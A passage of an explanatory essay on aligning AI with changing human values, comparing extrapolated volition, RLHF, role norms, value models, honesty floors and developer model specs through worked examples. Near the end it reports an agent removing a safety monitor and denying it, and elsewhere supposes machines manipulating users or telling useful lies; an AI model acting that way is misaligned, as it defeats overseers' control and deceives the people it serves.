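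A small minority could do great harm if the machine settled disagreements badly. In a 2023 note on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in a proposed method in which people's volitions bargain and a randomly chosen dictator takes over if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim, and any other dictator would create a future worth 1. For the other 99%, failing to agree is worth about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so they would do better to give the 1% everything and receive nothing, which is worth 0. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough to reject the method. But builders must then choose a better starting point for the bargaining before the machine can work out what humanity wants.

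### Whose volition, and from what date

Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people alive when the machine begins its work, and let their extrapolated volition decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. This is close to U″, with idealised preferences instead of actual ones and the machine's launch as the fixed date. In the town with the theatre and the sea wall, C would again have a say only if wiser versions of A and B wanted her to have one.

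The date the machine starts also matters within a single life. The extrapolation depends partly on what the Russian nobleman would want if he were more the person he wishes to be. At 25 he wishes to be someone who keeps his ideals, but at 60 he no longer does, so starting the machine at each age could give different results. More knowledge, such as learning how the peasants lived, might bring the results together, but nothing guarantees it. Yudkowsky accepts that the starting point matters, writing that the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self". If the young man's future is hard to predict, the machine should leave his options open, which is sensible but doesn't settle what his wife should do when he asks to revoke the document.

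Extrapolation weakens the incentive to influence people. Muehlhauser and Helm warn that a machine built to maximise the satisfaction of desires might rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. A machine that followed extrapolated volition would have no incentive to do this, because it would judge the plan by what people would want on reflection, starting from the minds they had before the rewiring. But Yudkowsky admits to an unsolved problem. The machine's actions would shape the future people whose regrets it is supposed to predict, so he needs an order of calculation that isn't circular. The order in which the machine presents facts and arguments to its models of people could also affect the result, just as an early year in the archives might turn Peter into a historian.

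### Whether self-revision prevents lock-in

Yudkowsky's main answer to the charge of lock-in is that his proposal is only a starting point, an "initial dynamic" meant to ask people what they want to replace it with. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a constitution or no machine at all. He also says the machine should change a rule now if people would predictably be horrified by it later. In a mailing-list message, he adds that the collective volition would itself determine what code the machine runs, so it isn't an outside standard for an independent machine to satisfy.

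Arbital asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built such a machine. If they had told it to promote glorious deaths in battle, it might still be doing so. They might have escaped some of their own errors by asking it instead for what they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments. That would be an improvement on U″, which would apply the Greeks' actual preferences for ever.

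But each revision needs the approval of the volition that the previous version calculates, and the first version calculates it from the first generation. That generation can correct any mistake it would recognise by extending its own standards. If C objects to something that A and B would still endorse after any amount of reflection, her objection has no effect unless they have already chosen to give her a vote. Yudkowsky also concedes that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each best by its own criteria. In that case, revision wouldn't undo the effects of the programmers' choice of starting definition.

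The first generation might even make its choices permanent. Yudkowsky guesses that the machine's successor would have a bill of rights, and that humanity might make it binding for ever, "even if we change our minds later". A permanent ban on torture would be easy to welcome, but people in 1800 might have wanted to make other things permanent too. Yudkowsky notes that even most abolitionists of that time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The Last Judge raises the same worry, because a person who inspects the future to catch disasters may also reject moral progress that shocks them.

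Two features reduce these dangers. The machine is supposed to wait where people's future decisions are unpredictable, and Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Those votes would come from living people, including C if she can vote by then. Self-revision therefore reduces lock-in but doesn't eliminate it, because the first generation's idealised wishes determine when and how power passes to anyone else.

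Recent critics doubt that idealised wishes should have this authority. *Position* (2026) objects that the proposal is "volitional all the way down". If idealised humanity approved of a benevolent deception, the machine would deceive people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky would reply that the machine should fail visibly and safely if there is no coherence. That is a good safety rule, but it would leave builders without a goal to give the machine. Arbital also advises against attempting anything this difficult with a first advanced AI. For now, extrapolated volition is therefore more a standard for judging other goals than a plan anyone could carry out.

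### The flaws compared

In this table, "inherited" means that a flaw is about as serious for the method as it is for preference utilitarianism. The RLHF entries apply to training with hired raters and a written guideline, except where they mention users.

| Flaw | Assistance games | RLHF | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a preference may not benefit the person | Inherited: satisfying preferences is the only aim | Avoided: ratings judge answers, not raters' lives | Reduced: people's wiser wishes replace their present ones |
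| False beliefs distort preferences | Reduced: the machine can allow for errors if its model of people includes them | Inherited: raters reward false answers that look right | Reduced: people "know more", but builders must decide how to inform them |
| Malicious preferences count | Inherited: Russell leaves their treatment open | Reduced: guidelines can exclude them | Reduced: some malice may fade on reflection, but the rest counts |
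| Behaviour doesn't reveal what people want | Inherited: the machine needs assumptions about which choices are mistakes | Inherited: training treats raters' biases as noise | Inherited: extrapolation needs even more assumptions about each mind |
| Present bias | Reduced: the machine can model it, but may then stop deferring | Reduced: hired raters don't face the user's temptation, though users who rate answers do | Reduced: predictable regret counts against an impulse |
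| Earlier and later values conflict | Inherited: the basic model treats a change as a correction | Inherited: nothing in the method says when old ratings should expire | Inherited: the result can depend on the starting date |
| Lock-in to one generation | Reduced: the machine keeps learning, but the basic model has no rule for newcomers | Reduced: developers can retrain, but they choose when and with whose ratings | Reduced: the machine can revise itself, but the first generation's volition controls the revisions |
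| Incentive to influence people | Inherited: the basic model only assumes it away | Inherited: training rewards whatever pleases raters | Reduced: making people easier to please gains nothing, but the order of calculation is unsolved |
| Comparing and adding up preferences | Inherited: everyone's preferences need weights | Reduced: a shared standard helps, but differing interests still produce a Borda count | Reduced: the machine acts only on broad agreement, but must still compare how strongly people object |

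## Alternatives to preference satisfaction and whether they avoid the problem with time

Assistance games, RLHF and extrapolated volition all have problems when people's values change, and some researchers would rather give machines a different aim. This is still unusual. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample probably exaggerates this tendency, because they started from four influential papers, mostly about training on human feedback, and collected later work that cites them.

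Instead of preference satisfaction, a builder could use norms for the machine's role, records of why people value things, fixed minimum standards such as honesty, or human flourishing. We can compare these using the example of Ruth, who at 24 belongs to a strict church. She asks her assistant to give a tenth of her income to the church, to recommend books that support her faith, and to talk her out of leaving if she ever considers it. Over the next six years she makes friends outside the church, reads more widely and gradually stops believing. At 30, she tells the assistant to stop the donations and help her write to her parents.

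Nobody has deceived Ruth, and her change is too slow and settled to be a lapse. A good rule should also give a similar answer for an atheist who made the opposite requests at 24 and had joined a church by 30.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards that suit its job. A tax program would follow the standards of good tax preparation, and a general-purpose assistant would try to live up to an ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in a system would help negotiate its standards. Since people use AI for many purposes, there would be many systems with different standards instead of one that serves humanity's combined preferences.

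*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital. Nurses may concentrate on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors concentrate on accurate diagnosis. Both professions accept principles such as respect for patients' autonomy, but pooling their preferences would hide the difference in what they concentrate on. A machine given norms for each role could follow the shared principles everywhere and adapt its other norms to the job it is doing.

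This approach is contractualist because the norms get their authority from people's agreement. Negotiators don't need to assign anyone a utility to agree on a norm, such as that assistants should keep secrets. The Nash product, which most people favoured over the sum of utilities in the experiment on compromises, is contractualist in a looser sense because it requires a utility for each person.

Role norms make part of Ruth's case easy. A good human secretary would stop the donations when she asked, because it is her money, without first deciding whether she was right about God. The norm stays the same while her preferences change, so the assistant doesn't have to weigh her earlier preferences against her later ones.

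Ruth's request to be talked out of leaving is harder. Negotiators could agree that assistants should ignore such requests, mention them once, or honour them for a limited time. Their choice would depend on how much power they think people should have over their later selves, which the Russian's wife also had to decide. But they could decide publicly and in advance, so that Ruth would know at 24 how far her instruction could bind her.

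The results depend heavily on who negotiates. *Position* objects that if the parties hold bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. Members of Ruth's church might agree, for example, that assistants should report doubters to the elders. Li also worries that the quality of the norms could depend on whether a community has the institutions to hold such discussions, which would favour groups that are already well organised.

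### Recording why people value things

An assistant that knew only that Ruth used to prefer donating would have to guess what she wants to do with the money now. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would also record her reasons. The name comes from philosophy, where thick concepts, such as cruelty or honesty, both describe and judge, while thin ones, such as "bad", do little more than judge.

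Ruth may have donated partly because she thought God commanded it and partly because the church fed poor families. After losing her faith, she would still care about the families, so the assistant could ask whether she would like to support a food bank instead. It couldn't infer this from a record of her past payments.

Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences mix values with everything else that affects behaviour, including addiction, fads and social pressure. Institutions then lose more information as they pass these preferences on. A recommender system measures a user's wish for meaningful connection as engagement, the company measures it as daily users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue.

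They also want their models to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. In a ranking of preferences, society's rejection of slavery looks like any other change of taste. A model that included reasons could also represent the idea of universal dignity behind the change.

Ruth's own change is harder to classify. She regards it as growth. Her former pastor might blame pressure from her new friends, and at 24 she would have agreed with him. Both can give reasons, so the builder of a model that records reasons must still supply a theory of which ones make a change legitimate. Edelman and colleagues don't want to impose any single vision of a good life. Philosophical accounts of moral learning may well identify clear cases of manipulation, but they seem less likely to settle a disagreement between a believer and someone who has stopped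 believing. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### A fixed floor

In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan would keep a few standards fixed even when people disagree. They think a machine's objective should be competence, meaning that it tracks reality well enough to solve the user's actual problem, and that it should pursue this objective accurately, honestly and lawfully. Within these standards, it can adapt to people's different values and ways of speaking. Kazeev and Phan want to test whether a model meets the standards using outside measures instead of approval. For example, developers could check its accuracy with forecasting scores and its honesty by comparing the confidence it expresses with its internal probabilities.

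It matters that honesty is a constraint rather than one more thing to maximise. Suppose Ruth asks whether her parents will forgive her. The assistant thinks they probably won't for years, but predicts that a reassuring lie would lead her to write a warmer letter and improve the outcome by 8 points. If honesty were worth 5 points, the assistant would lie. With honesty as a constraint, no gain can justify the lie, and the assistant can only choose what to emphasise and when to bring it up. Kazeev and Phan add the constraint because a machine graded on outcomes would discover many useful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits, which makes patients more likely to keep taking it.

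The floor protects Ruth throughout the six years without requiring anyone to know which values are really hers. The assistant can't lie about the church's history to keep her in it, or to reassure her that she was right to leave. But the floor doesn't settle what to do about the donations, since giving and not giving are both lawful and honest. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure competence, but Ruth's goal has changed.

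Lawfulness is also a problem in countries that punish people for leaving a religion. Kazeev and Phan treat it mainly as a ban on helping with things like fraud and bribery, and they don't claim that every law is just. An assistant in such a country would need some other principle before it helped Ruth. The honesty standard isn't completely fixed either. Kazeev and Phan accept that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch, so they would hold the assistant to a higher standard of honesty than the surrounding society and raise that standard as institutions allow.

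### Flourishing as a target

*Positive Alignment* more ambitiously proposes that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Researchers describe flourishing in terms of health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. The paper compares today's safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on illness, though studying illness alone could not show what a good life is. A machine could likewise avoid every listed harm and do little to help anyone.

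An assistant that treated flourishing as a score could serve Ruth badly. Suppose her relationships and her sense of meaning both rate 8 out of 10 while she is in the church, and the assistant predicts that both will fall to 5 for some years if she leaves. The total would drop from 16 to 10, so the assistant would urge her to stay, whatever she believed. If the score included life satisfaction, the assistant could also raise it by teaching her to expect less, as in Zinke's example of a machine that adjusts people's preferences to the world.

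*Positive Alignment* tries to prevent this by making flourishing "user-authored". It distinguishes what it calls consented guidance, in which people authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. But Ruth authorised guidance at 24, when she asked the assistant to talk her out of leaving, and the distinction doesn't determine how long her consent lasts.

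The most natural answer is that she can withdraw it at any time, so the present Ruth decides what is good for her. That protects her from her younger self. But the young Russian wanted to hold himself to an ideal he might later abandon, and nobody could use such a system to do that.

### What developers publish

Developers' documents combine several of these approaches. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version covers five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

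Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Users direct the model's work within limits set by OpenAI and each application's developers. Some of these limits resemble fixed minimum standards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using its models for severe harms such as acts of violence, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company left these "red lines" unchanged.

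Mowshowitz also quotes a passage from OpenAI that applies directly to Ruth. OpenAI warns that a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may help a user consider whether she would regret sending an angry email, or whether a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". But it must not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision" that she has already made.

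At 27, Ruth has doubts but hasn't left. An assistant that has read her messages for three years might correctly predict that she will, but under OpenAI's rule it shouldn't stop her donations for that reason. When she decides at 30, it should do as she asks. This is a clear and sensible way to handle values a person doesn't hold yet.

Values that Ruth may no longer hold are harder to handle. OpenAI wants the model to use past conversations and memories to understand what people want, but not to adopt a viewpoint just because it expects the user to like it. A user can still ask for a particular viewpoint, as Ruth did at 24 when she asked for books that support her faith. If at 27 she wants to read about how her church began, the model has to judge whether the old request still applies. It could ask her, which would fit OpenAI's advice to check when people might not endorse a request on reflection.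 Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. The angry email is arguably one of these easy examples, since most people's calmer judgement would be the same a year later.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), Microsoft released its own AI rulebook in September 2026. Anthropic has also written a constitution for its Claude models, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Good character might help a model respond to Ruth's doubts more sensitively than rules written in advance. However, she would find it harder to predict what the model would do with an instruction she gave six years earlier.

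Edelman and colleagues criticise documents like these for expressing values as plain text without explaining what values are or how they fit together, so much depends on how a language model interprets the words. Models also don't always follow these documents. Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

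### Who can change the standards

Replacing preferences with standards makes one part of the problem with time easier. An assistant can use a standard to decide what to do when Ruth changes her mind, without judging which of her values are better. But people's views about the standards change too, so each alternative needs a way to revise its standards.

| Alternative | Who can revise it | Effect on later generations | How a machine could influence the revision |
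|---|---|---|---|
| Role norms | Everyone affected, by negotiating | They live under the old agreement until they renegotiate it | By advising the negotiators |
| Recorded reasons | Each person, by giving new reasons, though builders choose what counts as a value | They inherit the builders' idea of what a value is | By suggesting reasons that people adopt as their own |
| Fixed floor | AI developers and researchers | It binds them by design | By persuading people with accurate but one-sided advice, if honesty tests miss it |
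| Flourishing | Users and communities, with many centres of oversight | Each community can change its own aims | By changing people's idea of a good life |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI, which invites public comment | OpenAI can change it at any time, but they can't | By helping people to draft and judge changes |

The less often people revise the norms, the more later generations are bound by earlier decisions. In the town that had to choose between a theatre and a sea wall, A and B might agree on norms for the machine just before C is born. If the town renegotiates only every 25 years, C will be 25 before she has any say. Edelman and colleagues regard slow renegotiation as a major problem because democratic feedback takes years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

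Frequent revision shortens the wait but gives AI models more chances to influence the result. People already consult these models about the rules for AI. When Mowshowitz assessed one of OpenAI's changes, he reported that Opus, one of Anthropic's models, had judged it to make no practical difference. This is harmless when one writer does it and tells his readers, but it would matter much more if most of the people revising a standard used the same model.

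Machines can also keep a standard in place without persuading anybody. Smart and colleagues point out that researchers are replacing human raters with synthetic data and AI judges, which could remove other ways to contest a model's values. If this year's model judges next year's using what it learned from last year's raters, old standards may be locked in without anyone choosing that, because nobody asked people again.

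The alternatives differ in how much a machine would gain by influencing people. A machine scored on human flourishing can have an incentive to influence them. A machine that just follows a norm against pressuring users has no score that rises when Ruth becomes easier to please. But an engineer who trains a model to follow norms still needs some way to score its behaviour, and if the score comes from people's approval, the model again has an incentive to influence them.

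### The case for going back to preferences

A preferentist can answer all of these proposals by asking who chooses the standards. Ruth's pastor, her new friends and a company in California would each choose differently. If one of them decides for everyone, the others can reasonably complain that a stranger's values govern their lives. Counting preferences at least gives everyone a say, including people no expert would have consulted.

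The justifications for these proposals also rely on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the norms, and people normally agree to what they prefer to the alternatives. Edelman and colleagues identify good changes partly by whether people would endorse them on reflection. Kazeev and Phan defend their floor as what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would want to encounter. *Positive Alignment* leaves each user to define flourishing. Most of these preferences are close to the informed preferences Harsanyi relied on.

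Edelman and colleagues have a good response, which is that informed preferences depend on values too, since someone has to decide what counts as informed. They add that even asking about preferences takes a theory of value, because one could ask about infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether Ruth values integrity, an interviewer might ask whether she would tell her parents a painful truth, but the interviewer must already understand integrity to know that the question is relevant.

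So preferences and values depend on each other. But using preferences to choose a standard is different from telling a machine to maximise preference satisfaction. Members of a chess club might vote on the rules for a tournament, and the referee then applies those rules without asking which player wants to win more. In the same way, people could choose norms for assistants by some fair procedure, and Ruth's assistant could follow them without calculating anyone's total satisfaction. Harsanyi, as a rule utilitarian, could accept much of this, although he would choose the rules by adding up utilities.

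The preferentist's argument therefore gives people a stronger reason to accept a standard than to make preference satisfaction the machine's objective. It also brings the problem with time back into the choice of standards, because a vote on the norms counts the preferences people have on the day of the vote, and Ruth would have voted differently at 24 than at 30.

### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences are often good evidence of what is good for people, but that satisfying them is not what makes a life go well. If a friend orders soup, you have reason to think it will be good for her. It may be good for her because it is warm and nourishing, and her wanting it is a sign of that. This explains why economists and engineers can learn so much from choices without accepting a preferentist theory of well-being.

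On Hausman's view, people's choices are good evidence of what benefits them when they are trying to benefit themselves, know the relevant facts and judge well. The evidence fails when any of these conditions isn't met. The deep ecologist who wants an unseen valley to stay wild isn't trying to benefit herself. Ron wants the wrong drug because he is misinformed. Li says that Hausman and other critics of preference satisfaction have pointed out that people can be misinformed in this way. Alice judges her dinner badly when she is hungry. Choices are also weak evidence when people have adapted to having few options, like the woman who never went to school.

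A machine's influence can weaken or even destroy the evidence that a person's preference gives about what is good for her. Suppose we have no idea at first whether leaving the church would be good for Ruth, so we put the chance at 50%. Suppose also that people like her come to want to leave in 80% of the cases where leaving would be good for them and 20% of the cases where it would be bad. Her wish to leave then raises the chance to 80%. But if her assistant is so persuasive that she would want to leave in 95% of the good cases and 80% of the bad ones, her wish raises it only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

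A machine that treated preferences as evidence would gain nothing by making Ruth want what she already has, because its goal would not be to satisfy her, whereas under real-time reward a machine could gain by changing Bob's values. It would also have reason not to influence Ruth before it had learned what she thought. But a machine that aimed directly at people's good might override their wishes whenever it thought those wishes were weak evidence. Like the machine that served Ron's informed preferences, it would need a separate rule to respect people's decisions.

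The evidence view gives a partial answer when earlier and later preferences conflict. The preference that rests on more relevant experience is better evidence, whether it came earlier or later. At 24, Ruth knew only life inside the church, while at 30 she knows something of both lives. That favours her later view, although six years of new friendships may also have changed how she remembers the old ones. Someone who had tried several religions by 24, but by 60 had forgotten most of what she learned, might have been the better judge at 24.

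Ruth's younger and older selves, though, disagree about more than experience. At 24 she thought the greatest good in her life was salvation, and if she was right, leaving the church could harm her more than anything else she could do. At 30 she thinks there is no such good to lose. Her preferences at each age follow from what she believed about God, so they are very weak evidence about which belief is true. An assistant can't settle that question, but it still has to decide whether to stop the donations. The best reason to stop them is that the money is hers and she has asked it to. That is a judgement about who should decide, and it would apply equally to the atheist who joined a church.
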